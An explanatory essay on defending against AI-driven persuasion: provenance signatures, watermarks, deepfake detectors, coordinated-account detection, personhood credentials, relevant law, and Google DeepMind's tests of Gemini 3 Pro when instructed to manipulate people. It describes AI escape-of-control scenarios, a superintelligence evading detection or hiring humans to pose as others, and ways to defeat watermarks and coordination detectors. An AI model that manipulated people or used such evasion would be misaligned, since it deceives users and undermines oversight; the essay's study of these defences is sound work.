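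The essay rates persuasion as perhaps ten times less dangerous than the more standard scenarios in which AI systems escape human control, but suggests that society-wide persuasion might play a significant part in about a quarter of those scenarios. Both estimates could be right, because persuasion could often contribute to a catastrophe but rarely be enough to cause one by itself. Kokotajlo gave a 5% chance that persuasion was a more important problem than AI alignment, the work of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend.

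Even a system with weapons might prefer persuasion at first. Persuasion requires few resources, leaves power stations and factories intact, and can delay resistance until other means are ready. Keeping the public indifferent for a few months might be enough, which would take much less skill than changing anyone's convictions.

Barnes also concedes that the essay focuses too much on whether dangerous persuasion arrives before AI that can plan. The bigger risk may come after developers have learned to make AI do what its users ask. Years of persuasive conversation could lead a ruler, or a whole electorate, to sincerely hold terrible values and then tell obedient AI systems to preserve them permanently. Researchers would find no malfunction, and the people in charge would see nothing to correct.

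## Marking and detecting generated media

Camera makers and software companies can attach signed records of a clip's origin, AI developers can hide a signal in their models' output, and platforms can run software that looks for traces of AI generation. Signed records and hidden signals are useful when the people who make and distribute a clip cooperate, which propagandists have little reason to do. Detection software doesn't need their cooperation, but it often fails on clips from generators it wasn't trained on. Labelling a video as fake gives the person in it only limited protection, because viewers can believe the label and still think worse of that person.

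### Signed records of origin

A provenance record is signed information that states where a media file came from and how it was edited. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), a project of more than 300 organisations and individuals. Suppose a reporter films a mayor's speech with a camera that follows the standard. Under the rules that C2PA (2025) describes, the process has four steps:

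1. Make statements. The camera lists facts about the clip, for instance that it has just created the file. An AI generator would state here that the content is synthetic.
2. Tie the statements to the clip. The camera calculates a hash, a short code derived from the file's contents, and adds it to the record. Any change to the contents, however small, produces a different code.
3. Sign the record. The camera signs the statements and the hash with a secret key. The key belongs to the device or its software, not to the reporter, and a certificate from an approved authority vouches for it.
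4. Add later edits. If an editor trims the speech with software that follows the standard, the software signs a new record that includes the old one.

A viewer's app recalculates the hash and checks the signature. If the hash matches and the signature is valid, the viewer knows that nobody has changed the file since it was last signed, and can see whether the signer is on a list of trusted signers. A time stamp can also show that the clip existed by a certain date, which helps when someone presents footage of last year's flood as today's.

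The record doesn't show that the mayor told the truth. C2PA itself states that provenance alone can't establish whether content is accurate. A signature also doesn't prove the scene was real, since someone could point the camera at a screen playing a fake. The history may have gaps too. If someone crops the clip with software that ignores the standard, the old hash no longer matches, but the next signer implicitly vouches for the crop, so viewers depend mostly on the last signer.

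Many viewers will never see a file's provenance record, because social media platforms routinely make altered copies of uploads and lose the record in the process. C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the record in an online store and use the picture to find it. A watermark can carry the record's identifier, or software can calculate a fingerprint, which stays nearly the same when the picture shrinks. A fingerprint may also match a different picture that looks similar, so C2PA recommends that a person check the result. If nobody stored a copy, viewers can't tell whether a clip lost its record or never had one.

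This makes a missing record hard to interpret. If no fake carries a valid camera signature, then

odds that an unsigned clip is fake = odds before ÷ share of authentic clips without a record

Suppose one clip in a hundred is fake. If only 5% of authentic clips still have their provenance records when they reach viewers, an unsigned clip has a 1.05% chance of being fake, so a missing record is almost no evidence of fakery. If 95% still have them, the chance rises to about 17%. Even then, most unsigned clips would be authentic, many of them presumably filmed on old phones, and a politician caught in one could cite the missing record as a new reason to call it a deepfake.

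### Watermarks in pictures and words

A watermark is part of the content, so it can survive copying that destroys a provenance record. *SynthID-Image* (2025) describes Google's system for images. An encoder changes the pixels of a finished picture by amounts too small to notice, and a matching decoder can later look for the pattern. Because the mark is added after generation, the same system works with any generator. Developers of such systems commonly train the encoder and decoder together and damage the pictures in between, for example by cropping or compressing them, so the decoder learns to find the pattern in poor copies. Google marks video in a similar way, frame by frame.

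Text has no pixels to adjust, so a watermark has to affect the choice of words. In one well-known method, software uses the previous word to divide the vocabulary at random into "green" words and the rest, and nudges the model towards the green ones. Anyone who knows how the software makes the division can count the green words and calculate

z = (green words − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Here T is the number of words in the text and γ is the share of the vocabulary that is green. Unmarked text would contain about γT green words, and z measures how many standard deviations the actual count is above that. If half the vocabulary is green and a 200-word text contains 130 green words, then z = (130 − 100) / √50, or about 4.2. Fewer than one in 50,000 unmarked texts would contain that many by chance.

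Short texts give much weaker evidence. A 20-word post with the same proportion of green words has 13 of them, which gives a z of 1.3, and about one unmarked post in eight would have at least that many. Paraphrasing also weakens the signal. If only 100 of the original 200 words still carry the mark, the expected count falls to 115 and z to 2.1, which about one unmarked text in fifty would reach. A platform could recover some of the signal by pooling an account's posts. Fifty posts with 13 green words each together give a z of 9.5, so a watermark might identify a fake account better than any single post.

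Watermarking helps identify generated media only if the model used to make it adds a watermark. People who run a freely downloadable model on their own computers can choose one that doesn't. A watermark also shows only that a tool that adds watermarks produced or altered the file, so a real photograph brightened with an AI editor may carry one. A dishonest politician could circulate a watermarked copy of authentic footage and cite the watermark as evidence that the footage is fake.

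### What detectors learn

Detectors look for traces of generation in unmarked files. A typical detector is a neural network trained on many clips labelled as real or fake, and it learns whatever separates the two groups. For example, many generators leave regular patterns in the fine detail when they enlarge a small picture. A face swap leaves different traces from a fully generated scene, so a detector tuned to one kind of trace may miss another, as *VendorBench-100* (Deshmukh, Rashidunnabi and colleagues, 2026) explains. A detector may also learn an accidental difference in its training data, such as heavier compression in the real clips.

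Researchers often measure detectors by AUC, the chance that a detector finds a randomly chosen fake more suspicious than a randomly chosen real item. Guessing gives 50% and a perfect detector 100%. High scores on old academic tests gave a misleading impression of how well detectors would do in practice. Chandra, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Deepfake-Eval-2024*, collected 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images that people had flagged as possible fakes in 2024. Three freely available video detectors had scored between 87% and 96% on earlier tests, but scored 63%, 51% and 50% on this material. (The paper gives the average fall for video as 50%, but its own table implies about 41%.)

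Commercial detectors did better. The best accuracy was 78% on videos, 82% on images and 89% on audio. The audio figure may be too high, because the researchers used commercial detectors to help decide which hard cases were fake. No product reached 90%, which the researchers estimated was the minimum accuracy trained human analysts would achieve. The material was unusually difficult, since people mostly submitted clips they couldn't judge themselves. But some of the weaknesses would matter with easier material too. For example, background music, which is easy to add, lowered the accuracy of retrained audio detectors by about 18%.

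*DF26* (Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues, 2026), the newest benchmark, tested nine academic detectors on 271 real clips and 2,420 clips from current generators. Each clip showed one person speaking for five seconds, without sound. The detectors had scored between 76% and 94% on a test of face swaps and animated faces, but scored only between 44% and 70% on the new clips. One did far worse than guessing on clips from Grok Imagine, with an AUC of 13.6%, which means it usually rated real clips as more likely to be fake than generated ones.

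All nine detectors were trained on a collection of manipulated faces published in 2019, which seems to explain much of the failure. When Shykula and colleagues retrained the best detector on clips from a recent generator, HunyuanVideo, its AUC rose from 77% to 96% on Google's Veo 3.1 but stayed at about 70% on Kling 3.0. Retraining on clips from another generator, LTX, lowered its average AUC across all generators. Newer training data can help a great deal, but nobody can tell in advance which future generators it will help with. The benchmark contains no commercial detectors, so it doesn't show how well the best available products perform.

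Detectors can find usable traces in generated clips even when the clips look real to viewers. Participants could hardly tell one type of LTX clip from real footage, yet three of the detectors reached AUCs of 80% to 84% on those clips.

Another approach is to learn how a particular person moves. *ExposeAnyone* (2026) presents a method that models how someone's facial expressions go with their speech, then detects fakes by looking for movements that don't fit. On clips of three people made with OpenAI's Sora 2, it had an average AUC of 94%, while earlier detectors failed. This could help protect a president, who appears in thousands of hours of film, but it can't help with an invented newsreader or a supposed witness whom nobody has seen before.

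### Why most flagged clips are real

When fakes are rare, even a very accurate detector has the same problem as human viewers. Suppose again that 1% of clips are fake, and that a detector catches 95% of fakes and wrongly flags 5% of real clips. Among 10,000 clips, it flags 95 of the 100 fakes and 495 of the 9,900 real ones, so

share of flagged clips that are fake = 95 ÷ (95 + 495) ≈ 16%

A detector more like the best commercial one in the 2024 test would do worse. If it caught 77% of fakes and wrongly flagged 21% of real clips (the 21% is a guess consistent with its accuracy), only about 4% of the clips it flagged would be fake. A detector that catches 95% of fakes could wrongly flag only about one real clip in a thousand if nine in ten flagged clips are to be fake.

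The same detector is much more useful where people have already picked out suspicious clips. If half the clips that readers send to a fact-checking desk are fake, 95% of those that the first detector flags will be fake. A platform could create similar conditions by checking only clips that are spreading fast or that users have reported. A person could then review the flagged ones.

A second detector would help if it made different mistakes. If it were as accurate as the first and its errors were fully independent, 78% of the clips that both flagged would be fake, compared with 16% using one detector. But detectors trained on similar data will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the real gain would be smaller.

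Advertised accuracy is also easy to misread because it depends on the mix of real and fake items in the test. Of the 100 images that Deshmukh and colleagues used to compare 36 systems, 79 were fake. A program that labeled every image fake would be 79% accurate, slightly better than the best commercial video detector in the 2024 test, without detecting anything. Buyers need to know how often a detector wrongly flags real material, and what share of their own material is likely to be fake.

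### Do labels help?

Even if platforms correctly identified every fake, viewers could still be influenced by them. *The Continued Influence of AI-Generated Deepfake Videos Despite Transparency Warnings*, by Clark and Lewandowsky, reports three experiments on deepfakes in which someone appears to confess to a crime or a moral offence. The experiments had 175, 275 and 223 participants, according to OwnYourAI's summary of the paper. Even after being warned that the video was fake, many participants still relied on it when they judged the person's guilt, including some who believed the warning.

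One explanation is that participants remembered the confession while the warning lost its influence. Another is that they thought they were being asked about the story in the video, as someone might discuss whether a film character is guilty. The second explanation would make the result less worrying. But Petrova (2026), in *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations even when viewers realize they are fake*, reports on a separate study in which political deepfakes reduced support for the politicians they targeted, and fact-checks didn't fully restore it.

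A label on text usually tells readers who wrote an argument rather than that an event never happened. In *Labeling Messages as AI-Generated Does Not Reduce Their Persuasive Effects*, Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2025) tested policy messages that were labeled as written by an AI, labeled as written by a human, or left unlabeled. The messages moved readers' views by 9.74 points on average. Nearly 95% of the people who saw a label believed it, but the labels had no significant effect on how far their views moved, how accurate they thought the message was, or whether they intended to share it.

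Other studies have found that labels do matter. *Persuasion with Large Language Models* (2024), a survey of the field, describes an experiment in which people judged arguments labelled as AI-written to be significantly less persuasive than identical arguments labelled as human-written, especially when the human label credited an expert. Ratings of persuasiveness may not match how much people's opinions change, which could explain part of the disagreement between studies.

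Readers may have good reason to ignore a label about authorship, because a good argument for a policy is just as good if a program wrote it. They need to know whether the claims are accurate and whether somebody is trying to steer them. In DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, a warning about the chatbot's political bias did weaken its effect. Information about motive may therefore weaken a message's effect more than information about authorship does, but this comparison is only suggestive because the two experiments used different messages and measures.

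Labels may also make unlabeled fakes more convincing, because viewers who get used to seeing "AI-generated" on synthetic clips may assume that a clip without the label is real.

### What the law requires

The European Union and California both began requiring generated media to be marked on 2 August 2026. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act sets separate duties for providers, who develop AI systems, and deployers, who use them professionally. California's AI Transparency Act covers companies whose generators have more than a million monthly users, according to Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026).

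| | EU, Article 50 | California |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden mark | Images, audio, video and text | Images, audio and video |
| Visible label | Required on deepfakes and on some text about matters of public interest | The company must offer users the option |
| Checking | Marks must be detectable | The company must provide a free detection tool |
| Later dates | 2 December 2026 for hidden marks from older systems | 2027 for large platforms, 2028 for cameras |

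The December date comes from the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending law that entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The date applies only to systems that were on the market before 2 August. Morgan Lewis' *EU AI Act's Transparency Rules* (2026) notes that the law didn't postpone the duty to label deepfakes. Cobalt, a law firm, says content already in circulation before 2 August doesn't need a mark.

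The EU's definition of a deepfake is broader than the usual one because it includes realistic fakes of places, objects and events as well as people. The duty to label text has a large exception for publishers, who don't need a label if a person has reviewed the text and somebody takes editorial responsibility for it. Private individuals who post deepfakes outside their work aren't deployers, so the labelling duty doesn't apply to them.

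The European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026) announced a code that sets out practical steps for meeting these duties. Companies don't have to sign it, but in *European Commission Publishes Final Code of Practice on Marking and Labelling* (2026), Jones Day expects the code to become an important reference point for showing that they comply.

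California requires the hidden mark to identify the generator, its version and the date. If a company learns that a licensee has disabled the mark, it must revoke the licence within 96 hours. Violations cost $5,000 each, and each day counts as a separate violation. From January 2027, large platforms will have to look for provenance data and show it to users, which addresses the problem of records that nobody sees. However, each company's free detection tool only has to recognise that company's own output, so a suspicious viewer may have to try several. In August the state senate was considering SB 1000, a bill that would extend the law to smaller generators.

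These laws will mostly affect people who already obey the law. Campaigns that put their names on synthetic advertisements will probably label them, but the operators of Storm-1516 won't. California's law also doesn't cover text, although the best evidence of AI persuasion comes from text conversations. The EU requires chatbots to tell users that they are AI systems, but the operators of a swarm account that poses as a worried father would ignore this rule, because following it would expose the account.

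### Against a superintelligent forger

Detectors work only if generated clips differ from real ones. Statisticians measure such a difference by the total variation distance, D, which runs from 0 for two kinds of clip with identical statistics to 1 for two kinds that never overlap. In a test with equal numbers of real and generated clips,

highest possible accuracy = (1 + D) ÷ 2

If D is 0.1, no detector can be right more than 55% of the time, even one designed by another superintelligence. A superintelligence that could bring D close to zero would therefore defeat every method that examines only the clip. Investigators could still check the clip against other evidence, as the analysts in the 2024 test often did by finding the original recording or confirming its source. These methods can work even if the picture has no flaws, but they require sources that the forger hasn't also corrupted.

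Forging a digital signature requires the secret key, and a better video generator doesn't help to find it. With the best publicly known methods on ordinary computers, finding a typical key takes about 2¹²⁸ steps. A machine that performed 10²⁰ steps a second would need around 100 billion years. Nobody has proved that there is no shortcut. A large quantum computer would provide one for the signature methods most widely used today, and a superintelligence might find others.

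It would probably be easier to steal a key, bribe an employee of a certificate authority, or tamper with a camera before it signs than to forge a signature without the key. The authority can cancel a stolen key's certificate, but only after somebody notices the theft. Signatures may therefore identify authentic footage even if recognising fakes becomes impossible, as long as enough signers keep their keys safe and enough viewers check the signatures.

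A valid signature doesn't prevent misleading use of real footage. Suppose a polling station closes for ten minutes because of a broken lock, and a bystander films the queue. Someone could spread the clip with a caption claiming that officials were turning away one party's voters. The hash, signature and time stamp would all be correct. Without generating any footage, a superintelligence could search millions of hours of genuine recordings for moments like this and choose the ones that best support a false story.

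## Verifying accounts and exposing coordination

A genuine clip with a false caption passes every check on the file, but the accounts that spread it may still reveal the operation. Investigators can look for accounts that act together more closely than independent people would, and websites can ask each user to prove they are a distinct person. Neither method requires judging whether a claim is true. In a recent test, detectors caught noisy campaigns written by a language model but mostly missed quiet ones. Proof of personhood would make fake accounts more expensive, though operators could still rent real people's accounts.

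### How investigators find coordinated accounts

The usual method builds a network from small coincidences:

1. Choose a signal. Two accounts may share the same links, post at the same moments or use the same wording.
2. Compare each pair of accounts with chance. If N links circulate in a week and two accounts pick theirs at random, they will have about (links posted by A × links posted by B) ÷ N in common. With 10,000 links in circulation and 50 posted by each account, that is a quarter of a link, so a pair with 20 in common stands out.
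3. Connect the pairs that stand out. Accounts with many such connections form clusters.
4. Inspect the clusters. A person checks when the accounts opened and what else they post, and looks for an innocent explanation, such as local newspapers that all use one news agency.

Real people don't pick links at random, so investigators give less weight to links that everybody is sharing. They also have to allow for how much each account posts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis (2026), in *TeleTwin*, measure the tie between two channels on the messaging service Telegram as

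strength of tie = matching posts ÷ √(posts by A × posts by B)

Two busy news channels with 1,000 posts each and 50 matches score 0.05, while two small campaign channels with 100 posts each and 30 matches score 0.30. When the researchers first counted matches without adjusting for the number of posts, big ordinary news channels looked more suspicious than the campaign.

### A test with AI-written campaigns

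These methods are hard to test on real platforms because nobody has a complete list of the fake accounts. Antonakaki and Ioannidis solved this problem by creating their own fake accounts. They collected messages from 195 public Telegram channels that covered the wars in Gaza and Iran in 2025, then added between 5 and 20 invented channels to their copy of the data, without posting anything on Telegram. A language model wrote about ten ordinary posts a day for each invented channel, plus either one or four that pushed a fictional story.

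The scores below are AUCs, so guessing would give 50%.

| Signal | Easier campaign | Harder campaign |
|---|---|---|
| Identical text | 100% when all channels post the same words | 36–53% when each rewords the message |
| Shared links | 100% when posts carry the same link | No use when they carry none |
| Timing | 95–97% when all post within five minutes | 42–54% when they spread out over six hours |
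| Similar wording | 86–93% for reworded stories with distinctive names | 74–80% for vague rumours without them |
| Similar meaning | 100% at four campaign posts a day | 87–94% at one a day |

An operator with a language model can easily defeat the first three detectors. The last one converts each post into a set of numbers that represents its meaning, so a paraphrase gets numbers close to the original's. This method worked even when half the channels wrote in Russian and half in English.

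Even with a score of 87% to 94%, an analyst who checked the ten most suspicious channels would have found at most one campaign channel. The detector adds up each channel's five strongest ties. At four campaign posts a day, 56 of a channel's 196 posts over two weeks belong to the campaign. If each matches one post from every partner, the five ties add up to about 1.4. At one a day, only 14 of 154 posts belong to the campaign, and the total falls to about 0.45. In one of those weeks, a tenth of the real channels scored above 0.44 because they relay the same news. About twenty real channels therefore look at least as coordinated as a channel that posts for the campaign once a day.

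When the threshold was lowered enough to catch eight of the quietest campaign's ten channels, the detector also wrongly flagged about 32 real channels, or 16.6% of them. It wrongly flagged 30% of the channels devoted to alternative geopolitics, 2% of the Palestinian and Arab ones and none of the Israeli ones. The wording detector had a different bias and flagged five of the eight Israeli channels during the war with Iran. A platform that acted on either detector automatically would punish some political groups far more than others.

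The test probably understates what a platform could do, because the researchers had only public messages, while a platform can also see which accounts share a device or login address. It may also understate what operators could do, since real operators can adapt when a platform removes their accounts. But full automation alone may not hide an operation. *Optimal and heuristic strategies for evaluating the influence of coordinated behavior* (2026) cites evidence that AI agents without direct human control coordinate in patterns similar to those of real campaigns.

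### Proving that a user is a person

A website could instead limit how many accounts one person can open. In *Personhood credentials*, Adler, Hitzig and colleagues (2024) propose a digital credential that shows only that its holder is a real person. It relies on AI systems being unable to appear in person or break modern cryptography.

Suppose a tax office issues the credentials. A woman proves her identity once, and the office checks that she hasn't already received one. Her phone stores a secret number that carries the office's signature. When she joins a discussion site, the phone calculates

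pseudonym = hash(secret number, name of the site)

In practice, nobody can recover the secret number from the hash. The phone sends the pseudonym with a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that the pseudonym comes from a properly signed secret without revealing the secret. If she tries to open a second account, the phone produces the same pseudonym and the site rejects it. Another site gets an unrelated pseudonym, so the two sites can't tell that they share a user, and the tax office doesn't learn which sites she visited.

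If she breaks the rules, the site can ban her pseudonym without knowing her name. This would hurt a swarm, since the operator couldn't replace each banned account with a new one. It would do less against Storm-1516, which relied mainly on established accounts with large audiences. A credential also doesn't show who wrote a post, so a verified user can still paste in text from a language model.

The nearest large-scale system is the digital identity wallet that every EU country must offer its residents by December 2026. *Clear Human Web* (Porcelli, 2026) explains how one registered organisation could check a wallet and issue anonymous tokens that any website could accept. But the current wallet design lets people hold several pseudonyms at one organisation, and delete one to get another. So the wallets can help check that a person is behind an account, but they can't yet enforce a firm limit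 of one account per person.

### Rented people, excluded people and powerful issuers

The cryptocurrency network Idena verified that its users were human, but a small number of people or groups still gained control of many accounts. From 2019, users proved they were human by solving picture puzzles at the same time worldwide, so hardly anyone could do it for several accounts at once. *Compressed to 0* (Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman, 2024) reports that bots didn't succeed in creating accounts during the period studied. But verified people earned between $2 and $14 every one to three weeks, and "puppeteers" began paying them to solve the puzzles and hand over control of their accounts. By May 2022, 23 people or groups controlled at least about 40% of all accounts.

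Idena had tried to prevent this by locking up part of each user's earnings, which a seller could withdraw even after selling the account. That made buyers wary of purchasing accounts but didn't stop ongoing rentals. If renting a person cost as much as Idena's rewards, 1,000 verified accounts would cost between $2,000 and $14,000 per round, which a government could easily afford. A credential that people needed in daily life would probably cost more to rent, because a ban could hurt the person who lent it. The operator would also have to recruit 1,000 people, any of whom might tell a journalist.

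A superintelligence might have little trouble recruiting people to pose as the owners of its accounts. *Security Risks of AI Agents Hiring Humans* (2026) studied a marketplace where AI agents can hire people, and found four offers to pay someone to pose under another person's professional identity. The most explicit one paid $60 an hour for attending job interviews and handling daily contact with colleagues in another person's name. A related advertisement drew 72 applications.

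Some people couldn't get a credential. Adler and colleagues cite an estimate that about 850 million people have no official identity document. If platforms gave verified accounts more prominence, readers might dismiss unverified accounts as bots. Dissidents might not trust the cryptography enough to use a credential, even if it protected them perfectly.

The issuer also gains power over its users. Porcelli shows that a government acting as issuer would know who held the tokens and how often they asked for more, though not which sites they visited. It could also stop someone from getting new tokens by revoking their identity document. Worse, a state that runs influence operations could sign credentials for citizens who don't exist, and a site could exclude these fake citizens only by rejecting all of that state's credentials, including those of real citizens.

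Having several issuers would give people a choice, which is why Adler and colleagues favour it. But it also raises the number of accounts one person can open:

most accounts per person = issuers the site accepts × accounts allowed per credential

A site that accepts ten issuers and allows one account for each credential would let a determined person open ten.

### Constant monitoring and simulated swarms

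Schroeder and colleagues want to make swarms more expensive to run and more likely to be caught, though they don't expect any defence to stop them completely. Their first proposal is for platforms to look constantly for unusual coordination, with public audits of how well the detectors work. They think voluntary measures may fail because fake accounts inflate the activity figures that platforms sell to advertisers. Advertising markets and app stores could therefore drop platforms that refuse to comply. The Telegram test suggests that the audits should at least publish the rate of false accusations for each political group.

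They also propose optional "AI shields" that would show users how likely a post is to come from a swarm and let them hide it. The software would run on users' devices, so it wouldn't need to share what they read. This seems less dangerous than deletion, since a wrong score wouldn't remove the post for everyone else. But if shields pooled their users' reports, a swarm could approve its own posts and report its opponents as bots.

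Testing detectors against simulated swarms before real ones appear is sensible but has proved difficult. Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram, in which AI agents imitated the real channels, and ran campaigns inside it. The meaning detector, which had been perfect against the same kind of campaign in real data, dropped to about 60%. Part of the drop occurred because the campaign channels posted more ordinary material in the simulation. But the simulated ordinary channels also resembled one another about 40 times as much as the real ones did, so the whole platform looked like one campaign. Some of these ordinary channels retold the campaign's story in their own words, and the detector mistook some of those for part of the campaign. Real platforms could develop the same problem as more people let AI write their posts.

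The last major proposal is an "AI Influence Observatory", in which universities, charities and international organisations would share evidence and publish verified reports of incidents. Schroeder and colleagues wanted the United Nations to back it in an earlier manuscript, but their published paper describes a looser network. Such a network is harder for one government to capture, but it cannot make platforms hand over data.

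Schroeder and colleagues warn that all of these measures could be misused. Genuine protest movements also post in sudden bursts, and a politician could discredit critics by calling them bots. Governments could enforce the rules selectively against platforms they dislike. The researchers worry most about their own proposal for openly labelled AI agents that answer manipulation with accurate information, because a government could use such agents to suppress dissent. They would allow the agents only under independent oversight and with public criteria for what counts as manipulation.

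### What platforms do now

X now shows where an account appears to be based and sometimes warns that the location may be false, as it did in the Storm-1516 case. Location is a weak signal because operators can route their traffic through another country, and honest people travel or reroute their own traffic for privacy.

X also lets volunteers add Community Notes to misleading posts. A note becomes public when enough raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful. Unlike coordination detection, this system has people judge a post's content, but it depends on knowing that the raters are independent. A swarm's accounts could vote like people from opposite camps and then agree on one note. Adler and colleagues point out that X tries to make this harder by requiring a separate phone number for each contributor, but they consider phone numbers too easy to obtain in bulk.

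Waiting for opponents to agree also takes time, and a note can only affect people who haven't yet seen the post:

share of reposts prevented = share still to come when the note appears × reduction caused by the note

If a note halves further reposting but appears after three-quarters of the reposts a post would otherwise get, it prevents only an eighth of them. The Storm-1516 video spread widely within a day, so a note on the second day would have come after many people had already seen it.

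Outside researchers need data to check how well platforms verify accounts and expose coordination. Adler and colleagues note that in 2023 Twitter, now X, ended the free access that had let researchers estimate how many of its accounts were bots. The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give qualified researchers access to data and to reduce risks to elections and public debate. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million under this law for the way it sold blue check marks that users could mistake for proof of identity, for shortcomings in its archive of advertisements, and for putting obstacles in researchers' way. These were failures of transparency, so the fine doesn't show whether the law can make a platform find and remove coordinated accounts.

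### One assistant instead of a thousand accounts

These defences don't work against a persuasive assistant that people choose to use. It is openly an AI and its users know who supplies it, so investigators have no cluster of fake accounts to find. Its conversations are private, so nobody outside the company can compare what it told different users just before a vote. Personhood credentials could prove to the company that its users are human, but they wouldn't show users whether the assistant's answers are slanted.

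## How developers test for manipulation and what the law forbids

A company can test its assistant on volunteers before release and watch for misuse afterwards, but outsiders can do only part of either. In Google DeepMind's tests, Gemini 3 Pro changed many people's minds about investments and policies, and telling it to manipulate them made only a small difference. Developers disagree about whether persuasion is a severe enough risk to hold up a release. The EU forbids manipulation by AI only if it causes or is likely to cause significant harm, and a federal judge has struck down California's laws against election deepfakes.

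### Nine experiments with one model

Akbulut and colleagues ran the same basic experiment nine times, once for each combination of three subjects (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the UK, the US and India). The 10,101 participants marked their view on a scale from 0 to 100 before and after learning more about the topic. About a third read information cards. The rest chatted for at least five exchanges with Gemini 3 Pro, which had one of two sets of hidden instructions. One set gave the model a position to argue for and told it not to invent facts or deceive anyone. The other told it to use particular manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt.

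The policy participants discussed questions such as whether the police should use live facial recognition. The finance participants divided an imaginary sum between a steady fund and a risky one. The health participants chose between two food supplements, one stronger and one with fewer side effects. The researchers then tested whether people would act on their views, for instance by giving up part of a bonus. They had invented the charities, funds and supplements, and told participants so at the end.

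The table gives the share of people with each outcome, calculated from the researchers' counts. "Strengthened" means someone who was neutral or already leaned the right way moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. An asterisk marks a difference from the cards that is unlikely to be due to chance.

| Outcome | Cards | Gemini with a hidden goal | Gemini told to manipulate |
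|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened view | 47% | 55%* | 56%* |
| Policy: changed sides | 31% | 46%* | 49%* |
| Policy: agreed to sign a petition | 34% | 39%* | 40%* |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| Finance: strengthened preference | 17% | 42%* | 49%* |
| Finance: switched to the other fund | 35% | 62%* | 65%* |
| Finance: asked to see an adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% |
| Finance: staked bonus on their choice | 52% | 60%* | 62%* |
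| Health: strengthened preference | 58% | 50%* | 59% |
| Health: switched supplement | 46% | 41% | 55%* |
| Health: asked to see an adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% |
| Health: gave up bonus for a trial | 10% | 10% | 11% |

The paper reports these results as odds ratios, which can look more dramatic than the shares. For strengthened preferences in finance, it compares the manipulative version with the cards like this:

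odds ratio = (316 ÷ 328) ÷ (99 ÷ 489) ≈ 4.8

Each bracket is the number of people who strengthened their preference divided by the number who didn't. That ratio rose nearly fivefold, while the share of people who strengthened their preference rose almost threefold, from 17% to 49%.

The chats changed actions less than beliefs. They raised petition signing by 5 to 7 percentage points and bonus staking by 8 to 10, but had no clear effect on the other four actions.

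In health, participants found Gemini repetitive and poorly informed, rating its knowledge at about 3 out of 5, compared with more than 4 for policy. The researchers suspect that its built-in caution about medical topics made it dull to talk to. The cards were also unusually effective in health, perhaps because they looked like reviews from other users. The weak health results therefore don't show that people are hard to manipulate about their bodies.

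The comparison between countries has a similar problem. Outcomes in India differed from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, and Akbulut and colleagues conclude that results from one region may not apply elsewhere. This is sensible advice, but the comparisons pool everyone in a country, including those who only read cards. They show that people in India answered differently, perhaps because they were readier to say yes to any request, but they don't show that AI affected them differently.

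King (2026) cautions in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation* that behaviour in a controlled setting does not necessarily predict behaviour outside it. Google DeepMind plans to add audio, video and AI agents to its tests. It has not yet tested companionship or romance, where a manipulator would have much more time.

### More tactics, little more success

The researchers had a language model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, after checking its judgement against 5,401 ratings by crowd-workers and others by experts. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of Gemini's replies when the instructions asked for such tactics, and in 8.8% when Gemini had only a hidden goal. But the two versions of Gemini differed by less than four percentage points on every outcome in the policy conversations, and chance could explain those differences.

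The instructions to use manipulative tactics probably helped a little. Before rounding, the manipulative version came out ahead in all twelve rows of the table, and its lead was statistically significant in three of them (strengthened preferences in finance and both beliefs in health). If the instructions made no difference and the rows were independent, the chance of leading in all twelve would be 1 in 4,096, the same as getting twelve heads in a row. The real odds are less extreme because the same people appear in several rows. The tactics also may not explain the difference, since the other version was told not to invent facts.

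People changed their minds less often in conversations where Gemini appealed to fear or guilt, and more often in those where it disparaged another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for testing so many of them. A model may also appeal to guilt when the listener is already resisting, which would make guilt look ineffective even if it helped.

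Tests without human participants, in which a second AI model plays the listener, are far cheaper. When the researchers ran such tests, the share of Gemini's replies that were manipulative rose to 64.5% with explicit instructions and 22.3% with a hidden goal, more than twice the rates with real people. The researchers attributed the increase to simulated listeners behaving differently from real ones. So a simulation can show that a model will use manipulative tactics, which counts as process harm whatever the result, but it can't show whether people would change their minds. A model that used none of the eight tactics would score zero but could still be very persuasive, for example by making many factual claims.

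### What each company's threshold triggers

Google DeepMind is the clearest example of a developer with a formal limit on manipulation. *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, September 2025) announced the limit. A model reaches it if its conversations can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, and could reasonably cause additional harm on a severe scale as a result.

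Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), an alert at a level below the limit first prompts a closer study. If the model has reached the limit, the company recommends stronger security for its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to protect them against insiders and well-resourced criminals. The company must also build safeguards and write a safety case, a documented argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal body has to approve the safety case before release. The company's reason for not recommending even stronger security is that manipulation does its damage slowly and society can defend itself.

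The framework has two gaps. Google DeepMind may accept more risk if a rival has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards, so one careless developer can lower the standard for everyone. The safeguards also apply only to releases outside the company. Google DeepMind considers its ordinary background checks and access controls sufficient against misuse by its own staff, so the framework does not address an executive who secretly biases an assistant's answers.

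The limit also depends on tests that can detect a dangerous change. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes an experiment with 610 British participants. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative tactics more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but the experiment found no statistically significant difference in persuasiveness between them. The company concluded that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the limit or come near the alert level. But Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) point out in *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* that the odds of belief change had roughly doubled on average, although the experiment had too few participants to rule out chance.

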